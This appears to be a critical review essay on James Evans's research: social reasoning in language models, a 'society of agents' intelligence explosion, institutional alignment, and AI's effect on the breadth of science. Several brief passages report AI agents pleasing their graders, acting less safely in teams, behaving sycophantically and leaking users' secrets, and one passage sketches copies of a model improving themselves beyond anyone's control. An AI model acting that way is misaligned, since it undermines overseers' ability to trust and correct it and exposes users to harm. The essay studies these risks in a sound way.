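The two Qwen versions eventually converged, while the Llama version that started with monologues was still far behind at step 150. This is the best evidence in the study, since both groups saw the same puzzles with correct answers. But the sample texts in the paper differ in more than the number of voices. In the sample dialogue, one character works toward 20 and notices that the target is 32, and the other starts recalculating. The sample monologue goes straight to the solution. So the dialogues may have taught the models how to recover from a failed attempt, which a monologue could teach just as well. The experiment didn't include a monologue with mistakes and corrections, which would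 have separated these explanations.

A dialogue-trained model also learned faster than an untrained one when the task changed to spotting false political headlines. That test had no monologue group, so it can't show whether the dialogue mattered.

Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind simulating such a discussion. They point to a tradition in social theory, including George Herbert Mead, that treats individual thought as internalized conversation. If that is right, correcting yourself is already a small debate. But then almost any sign of second thoughts counts as social, and it is hard to say what sort of trace would count against the theory. The experiments are good evidence that rewarding correct answers produces self-questioning text, and that such text helps small models solve puzzles. They don't yet show that the benefit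 comes from having several distinct perspectives.

### The next intelligence explosion

Two months later, Evans and two colleagues from his Google team wrote in a Science essay, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems. This overstates the January study, whose correlational analysis attributed a little more than 20% of the advantage to social behaviours.

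The rest of their argument is historical and doesn't depend on reasoning traces. They say earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with group size. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge in institutions that outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what they did for the whole economy, so in a sense the system was more intelligent than he was. LLMs continue the sequence because they learn from the written record of this social life.

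Evans and colleagues expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents in shifting combinations. They conclude that we should stop expecting one enormous mind that improves itself until it surpasses everyone. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the problem and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could do the same.

The history is less helpful for predicting AI's development than it looks. Primates are an awkward example because the hypothesis the essay cites links larger groups with larger brains, so individual brains improved too. People also had to cooperate partly because nobody could enlarge or copy a brain. Developers can do both with AI, so what happened when individuals were hard to improve may not apply.

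In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a blog post about the essay, an admirer of Evans raises the further problem that groups can be collectively stupid. Diminishing returns in academic science suggest that adding more minds doesn't keep adding intelligence, and a society of AI agents might reach the same limit as the society it learned from. The blogger also warns about the vested interests of people who promise breakthroughs, which is a fair point about three authors with positions at Google.

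Rapid self-improvement doesn't need a single mind. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of its best model as researchers, and they design a better model, which takes over the research. This society of agents would have a division of labour and plenty of mutual criticism, but it could still improve very quickly, and one company, or nobody, might control it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes this feedback seriously. Its Q3.5 Timelines Update of November 2026 reports that all its authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They rely mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. The forecast rests on limited evidence and could easily be wrong by years, but Evans's argument gives no reason to expect slower progress.

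Evans and colleagues base policy advice on their picture of intelligence as social and plural. They say that worrying about a single supreme mind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". But many of those policies would be just as useful against a fast-improving society of agents. By July, Evans sounded more worried. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White (2026) mention Anthropic's data on models that help build their successors, and say they share much of the alarm about AI advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern it.

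### Courtrooms for AI agents

If advanced AI takes the form of a society of agents, making each agent well behaved may not be enough. Evans and colleagues compare RLHF to a parent correcting a child, and say it can't scale to billions of agents. They propose institutional alignment, which governs agents through roles, norms and mutual checks. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury do, whoever fills those roles. In the same way, an AI at a labour department might audit a company's hiring algorithm, and an AI in the judicial branch might check risk assessments made by an executive-branch AI.

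The objection that RLHF can't scale to billions of agents is mistaken as it stands, because developers can train one model with RLHF and then run as many copies of it as they like. A better argument is that agents can behave well individually and still behave badly together.

Evans had already studied groups of agents, with more hopeful results. In *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024) put ten agents based on Anthropic's Claude 2.1 into a simulated cocktail party. For 30 rounds, the agents invited one another to chat, without assigned roles or topics. They increasingly kept to familiar partners, and the conversations of close pairs became less like the average conversation.

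Some of the agents then played a game in pairs. Each player starts with $100 and puts some of it into a shared pot, which grows by 30% before the two players split it equally. If the players contribute $c_1$ and $c_2$, the first ends up with

$$100 - c_1 + 0.65\,(c_1 + c_2).$$

Each dollar a player contributes returns only 65 cents to that player, so a selfish player gives nothing. If both give everything, each ends up with $130. Agents with no shared history gave $72.50 on average, while two pairs from the party gave about $88 and $97. The researchers then introduced a player who never gave anything. After meeting it, agents with no history cut their contributions to $34, and their next partners cut theirs as well. In two groups from the party, the agent that met this player still gave about $80 and $87, and the drop did not spread to other agents.

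Lai and colleagues read this as a sign that agents can develop norms that protect a group. The experiment was small, using copies of one model and a few agents from one party, though a repeat with Claude 3 gave consistent results. The researchers also admit that the party talk was relentlessly positive, even sycophantic. An agent that has just read pages of warm conversation about the common good will probably write something generous next. The claim that agents left to themselves become more diverse has even less support. When asked to write sentences from seven unrelated words, pairs that had formed freely didn't produce significantly more varied sentences than a single agent. Variety clearly increased only when the researchers paired agents from distant parts of the network.

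Recent work with agents that do real jobs is less encouraging. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) gave software and consulting tasks to teams of agents, each trained to be safe. The teams acted less safely than single agents. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who don't help because somebody else might. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

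This supports Evans's claim that training each agent isn't enough, but only part of his proposal worked reliably. Appointing one agent as safety lead helped, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, which fits the courtroom comparison's emphasis on clear roles and written rules. Group chats and mutual critique, which allow the open disagreement that Evans and colleagues call a resource, didn't reliably help.

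*Worse Together*, another study from November 2026, by Paliskara and colleagues, is harder for Evans to accommodate. In four simulated settings where users shared a resource, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Evans could reply that separate agents need rules. His essay cites Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage common resources such as pastures and fisheries without a central owner. He could add that one agent serving everybody holds a lot of power, which he wants to avoid. Both replies are reasonable, but in making them Evans would be conceding that plurality has drawbacks that good institutions have to overcome.

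Mutual checks also work only if the agents fail in different ways. Suppose an auditor misses 10% of violations. Two auditors who make independent mistakes will both miss only 1%, but two copies of one model looking at the same evidence may both miss nearly 10%. Human judges and prosecutors automatically have some independence because they have different lives and interests. AI agents from a handful of companies don't, even if they are given different job titles. An agent that has learned to please its grader, as the o3 snapshots had, might also try to please an auditor.

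Weyl and colleagues offer a more practical version of these ideas in their July essay. They call for "reverse alignment", meaning investment in institutions, skills and rules that prepare society for AI, in addition to preparing AI for society. They also think today's agents are too helpful to be safe partners, because a stranger can trick them into giving away their users' secrets. They want agents to begin with small exchanges and earn more trust as they build a track record, under standards that work across companies. This would address the naivety that made the agents at the cocktail party look so cooperative. But copying complicates the proposal, because if an agent with a good reputation splits into a thousand copies, somebody has to decide whether all of them inherit that reputation.

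### Did Evans change his mind?

In March 2025, Evans and his coauthors called talk of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". A year later, he was writing about billions of interacting minds, most of them non-biological. The 2026 essay cites the 2025 article to support the idea that AI is human social intelligence in external form, but doesn't mention the article's argument against thinking of models as agents.

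The two can be read as compatible, because the article was about large models and the essay is mostly about systems that people build from them by adding tools, memory and other agents. A newspaper may be an agent even though its printing press isn't. The article also allowed that artificial agents were possible in principle. Both pieces reject the idea of a single superintelligent mind and look to markets, bureaucracies and courts to understand what AI will do.

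But the essay also finds a society of debating perspectives inside every reasoning model, before anyone adds tools or other agents. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a large model is a technology like print. The article also recommends studying the history of earlier technologies rather than speculating about superintelligence, whereas the essay says an intelligence explosion is "already here".

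Evans has held the plural view since well before the Science article. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), a critique of the AI industry that he wrote with six others, described intelligence as social and relational, and favored many cooperating technologies over a single general intelligence. It also objected to autonomy as a goal, because systems that work without people tend to concentrate money and decisions in the hands of a few engineers. But in 2026 Evans looks forward to agents that copy themselves and delegate to their copies, as long as people and institutions keep them in check. Farrell and Shalizi, whose "category error" charge came two months after his essay, haven't adopted this view.

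## What AI does to the range of questions science asks

Human scientists already form a society of minds that check one another, similar to the one Evans expects AI agents to form. Long before ChatGPT, he began studying how well that society explores possible questions, and he has repeatedly found that what helps a scientist's career can narrow the range of questions a field asks.

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans analysed millions of biomedical abstracts and found that papers introducing new chemicals, or new links between chemicals, were more likely to have a large impact, but the extra reward didn't make up for the risk of having nothing to publish. Rzhetsky, Evans and colleagues found in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015) that the usual strategy of working close to well-known molecules supports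 steady careers but is a slow way to explore a mature field. Their simulations suggested that scientists would discover more if they took more risks and published their failures.

Evans has studied where riskier research comes from. In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts* (2023), Shi and Evans found that surprising combinations of ideas tend to have outsized impact and often come from scientists who take their methods to a distant discipline. In *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (2022), Xu, Wu and Evans found that teams with shared leadership produce more novel work than hierarchical teams, which mainly raise the output of the people at the top.

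### Small teams and disruption

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) used citations to separate work that opens a new direction from work that extends an old one, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. If later authors cite a study but none of the sources in its reference list, they probably see it as a fresh starting point. If they cite the study together with its sources, they treat it as one more step along an existing path. The disruption index is

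$$D = \frac{n_1 - n_2}{n_1 + n_2 + n_3}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of later papers that cite only the study, $n_2$ the number that cite both the study and its sources, and $n_3$ the number that cite only the sources. Suppose that six later papers cite only the study, two cite it and its sources, and two cite only its sources. Then $D = (6 - 2)/10 = 0.4$, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Across more than 65 million papers, patents and software products, the index fell as teams grew. It also fell when the same person moved from a smaller team to a larger one, so the pattern doesn't just reflect who joins large teams.

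A weakness of the index is that drawing on famous sources pushes a study's score toward zero, because many papers will cite those sources and not the study. With 1,000 such papers instead of two, the study in the example would score 4/1,008, or about 0.004, although the people who cite it treat it exactly as before.

### How the Nature study measured AI's effect

Evans had earlier blamed online journals for narrowing science. In *Electronic publication and the narrowing of science and scholarship* (2008), he reported that as journals went online, researchers cited newer papers and concentrated their citations on fewer of them. Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2009) disputed this in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, finding that citations were spreading over more papers.

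He returned to the question with three colleagues from Beijing in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Nature published in January 2026. Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics because they wanted papers that use AI rather than develop it.

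To find those papers, they trained BERT, an older language model, to classify titles and abstracts. They started with papers from eight AI journals and conferences as positive examples and a random sample of other papers as negative ones. They then used the trained model to identify more AI journals and conferences, and trained it again on the larger set. Twelve experts checked the results on 1,320 papers. The model scored 0.875 on F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. One false alarm was a geology paper that contained the words "deep" and "representing".

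The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. "AI" is a broad category here, as Farrell notes in *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*. The most common methods include neural networks and principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901.

To compare how much ground the papers cover, Hao and colleagues turned each title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers. For a batch of $n$ papers at positions $\mathbf{p}_i$, they computed the average position $\mathbf{c}$ and took the distance from there to the farthest paper:

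$$\text{KE} = \max_{1 \le i \le n} \lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{c} \rVert$$

They call this the knowledge extent. In two dimensions, for example, four papers at (0, 0), (6, 0), (0, 8) and (6, 8) have their centre at (3, 4). Each paper is 5 units from the centre, so the knowledge extent is 5. A larger batch of papers tends to have a larger extent by chance, so the researchers compared batches of equal size. In each discipline, they compared 1,000 random AI papers with 1,000 random other papers, and repeated this 1,000 times.

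They also measured follow-on engagement, which is how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another. For example, five papers that cite one study could have 10 links among them, so three links would mean 30% engagement.

| Measure | AI compared with non-AI |
|---|---|
| Papers per scientist per year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per scientist per year | 4.84 times as many |
| Average time until a junior scientist leads a project | 7.33 years against 8.70 |
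| Team size | 1.33 fewer people |
| Knowledge extent | 4.63% smaller |
| Follow-on engagement | 22% lower |

AI papers had a smaller knowledge extent in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. A single outlying paper can determine a batch's knowledge extent, but AI papers also had lower entropy, which depends on how evenly all the papers are spread out.

Hao and colleagues think the low engagement reveals "lonely crowds", in which many researchers work on the same popular problem without building on one another's results. Engagement could also be low because the researchers work on different problems. A geologist and a cancer researcher who use the same image classifier will both cite its inventors but have no reason to cite each other. Consistent with this, papers that cite an AI paper cover a slightly wider range of topics, by 3.46%, than papers that cite a non-AI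 paper.

As evidence of overlapping work, the researchers report that among papers that share a source, the closest pairs that don't cite each other are 76.51% closer together than the closest pairs that do. But their sample had about ten times as many non-citing pairs, and the closest pair in a larger set tends to be closer by chance.

### Has science become narrower?

Hao and colleagues write in their abstract that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". Their comparison doesn't support this, because they compared AI papers with other papers rather than comparing science as a whole with and without AI. Papers that use telescopes also cover a narrower range of topics than all other papers, but the telescope didn't narrow science. AI would narrow science if researchers left other topics for ones that suit AI and nobody took their place. AI papers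 make up 0.75% of the sample, so this can't have happened on a large scale, though their share is rising fast.

Some of the 4.63% may also come from shared vocabulary. The embeddings use titles and abstracts, so two papers that both describe a neural network are probably closer together than their subjects justify.

In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) support the finding with a different method. They classified more than 227 million scholarly works and sorted them by topic. In most fields, the five most popular topics' share of AI papers was about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. But some topics in the database are themselves about AI methods, so AI papers will naturally cluster in them. Hao and colleagues, who used the same database, list "Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition" among the main topics of AI papers in medicine.

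Tracking whole disciplines over time is a more direct test. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year they measured how much the vocabulary of random pairs of papers differed. The difference stayed flat in physics and mathematics. Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to grow more alike, especially after 2022, but much of this came from standard passages about licences, data sharing and each author's contribution. After the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, the trend was much closer to flat.

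Computer science did narrow, at a nearly constant rate, as researchers concentrated on deep learning. But that narrowing began well before ChatGPT, and the Nature study excluded computer science. Random pairs of papers have little in common, so their average similarity would hardly change if a few small topics disappeared. Evans could therefore still be right about neglected questions, but a general narrowing of science by 2025 looks unlikely.

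Other researchers have found that AI papers are more original than most. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) analysed over a million publications and found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. Their measure combines novelty with citations, so it partly reflects the attention AI papers get. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining known ideas in unusual ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem did better at introducing new terms.

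This can be true while AI papers as a group cover a narrower range of topics, since a thousand researchers can each find an unusual combination in the same popular area. Hao and colleagues report that AI papers have lower disruption scores than other papers. This is surprising because AI papers have smaller teams, and Wu and colleagues found that small teams produce more disruptive work. The low scores may mean that AI favours developing old ideas, but they may also reflect which papers AI research cites. Castro-Torres and colleagues estimate that nearly three quarters of AI papers cite computer science, and if the cited papers are famous methods papers, the disruption score will be close to zero whatever the study achieved.

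### Does AI make careers?

The career figures may reflect self-selection, because ambitious scientists with good funding may be quicker to try AI. Hao and colleagues also count scientists as AI users if they have published at least one AI paper, which makes prolific scientists more likely to qualify. If AI papers were scattered among scientists at random, at the actual rate of 0.75%, someone with 100 papers would have a 53% chance of counting as an AI user, and someone with 10 papers only a 7% chance. AI users would then look much more productive even if AI did nothing for them.

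The gap is much smaller under the researchers' best control. They compared 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar early records but never used it. By year ten the AI users had 24.45% more citations a year and published 9.61% more papers. That is a useful advantage, but far from three times the output. Even these figures may be too high, because the comparison group leaves out anyone who took up AI later, which probably removes some of its more productive members. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

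Citations aren't a reliable sign of quality here either. Castro-Torres and colleagues found higher retraction rates for AI papers throughout the social sciences and in nearly all the health sciences. In dentistry, for example, journals retracted 0.92 of every 1,000 AI papers, compared with 0.44 of every 1,000 other papers.

### The pull of data

Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers to topics with plenty of data. For each topic, they counted how often papers used words such as "data" and "dataset". This count correlated with the share of AI papers at 0.24 before 2015, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 from 2023. A topic's earlier impact and its funding priority barely correlated with AI use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives some support, since it finds the clearest AI breakthroughs in fields with good data infrastructure, such as structural biology.

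Evans says on the University of Chicago's Big Brains podcast that scientists collected the most data where they already expected the best results. AI then speeds up work in those areas, he says, until scientists have "over-farmed the region".

This may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. When the researchers compared topics with similar amounts of data, AI papers still covered a narrower range in every group. Counting the word "data" is also a crude measure, because AI papers themselves use the word often.

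The pull may also weaken as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists do more incremental research. Only highly capable AI leads them to more novel work. The AI proofs of 2026 show how much models can do without large datasets, although the best known answered famous old questions and didn't raise new ones.

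### What scientists do with AI now

Only 4.8 million of the 41.3 million papers date from 2023 or later. Hao and colleagues got similar results for that period, but it was too short to repeat the career analysis. Their classifier also misses any use of AI that a title or abstract doesn't mention, so a chemist who gets ideas and code from a chatbot would usually count as not using AI. Castro-Torres and colleagues found AI methods in 7.6% of articles in the journal PLOS ONE when they searched the full text, but only 2.1% when they read the abstracts.

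*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) gives a better view of such use. It combines a survey of over 600 scientists with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Most of the team came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They reported saving almost seven hours a week and putting most of that time into more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check what AI produces.

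The scientists estimated their own savings, and the survey doesn't show which questions they chose. But it suggests that science is no longer limited mainly by a shortage of ideas. If it is limited by testing instead, its range will depend on which hypotheses scientists test, and those who need to publish steadily have reason to pick the safe ones.

Publishing more papers could also narrow attention by itself. Chu and Evans (2021) found in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that when a field publishes more papers each year, citations go disproportionately to already well-cited papers, and new work has trouble gaining attention.

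Chatbots may influence the choice of questions more directly. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions, but typically brought the idea themselves when they were developing a specific question. If thousands of scientists ask the same model what to study, they may get similar answers, which would be a case in research of the homogenization discussed in the Science article. Nobody has yet shown that this has narrowed a discipline.

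### Hypotheses that people would miss

Evans wants to use AI to find the places that scientists are likely to overlook. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023), Sourati and Evans first built a model of what scientists are likely to discover. It works roughly like this:

1. List the authors of each paper, the materials it mentions and any property it studies, such as the ability to turn heat into electricity.
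2. Start at the property and pick a random paper that studies it. From that paper, pick a random author or material, then another paper with the same author or material, and so on.
3. Repeat this many times and treat each walk as a sentence, so that a word-embedding algorithm places authors, materials and properties in one space.
4. Rank the materials that nobody has yet linked to the property by how close they are to it.

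Suppose Ana studies the property and has written a paper with Ben, who works on material B. A walk can go from the property to Ana, from Ana to Ben and from Ben to B. They could make the connection in a conversation, so B gets a high rank. The authors on the path are also likely to make the discovery. Sourati and Evans trained the model on older papers and checked its predictions against later ones. Including the authors improved predictions by up to 400% over models that used only the content of the research, especially on topics with few papers.

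To reverse the method, they looked for materials that seem promising based on the scientific text but are hard for any scientist to reach through colleagues and past work. In a made-up example, material B scores 0.9 for promise and 0.8 for reachability, while material C scores 0.8 and 0.1. Scientists will probably find B on their own. Subtracting reachability from promise gives B 0.1 and C 0.7, so the reversed method recommends C.

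Sourati and Evans checked their recommendations against theoretical calculations of the materials' properties. They couldn't wait for scientists to confirm them, because the method is designed to recommend discoveries that scientists probably won't make. Evans says on Big Brains that the match was strong and that his group is working with laboratories on real tests. He expects easy discoveries in the empty areas between fields, because few scientists want to "die in the forest alone". But he points out that scientists seldom publish failures. Some areas may look empty because people tried them and got nothing.

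Hypotheses alone also won't help scientists who already have more than they can test. Evans's other proposal, made with his coauthors on the Nature study, comes closer to addressing that problem. They want AI to extend what scientists can sense and do in experiments, so that it gathers new kinds of data. They argue that major discoveries have mostly followed new ways of observing nature. On the podcast, Evans mentions that dogs can smell Parkinson's disease years before other tests detect it. Medical scans, by contrast, come in formats designed for human eyes, so an AI that learns from them starts with only the detail those formats preserve.

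AI is still weak at this kind of work. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall (2026) sums up the Google survey by noting that AI isn't helping as much in the lab. New instruments are also slow to build and may find nothing. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans found that such risks aren't worth taking for the individual scientist. A University of Chicago summary of the Nature study therefore calls for incentives to do research where data is scarce.
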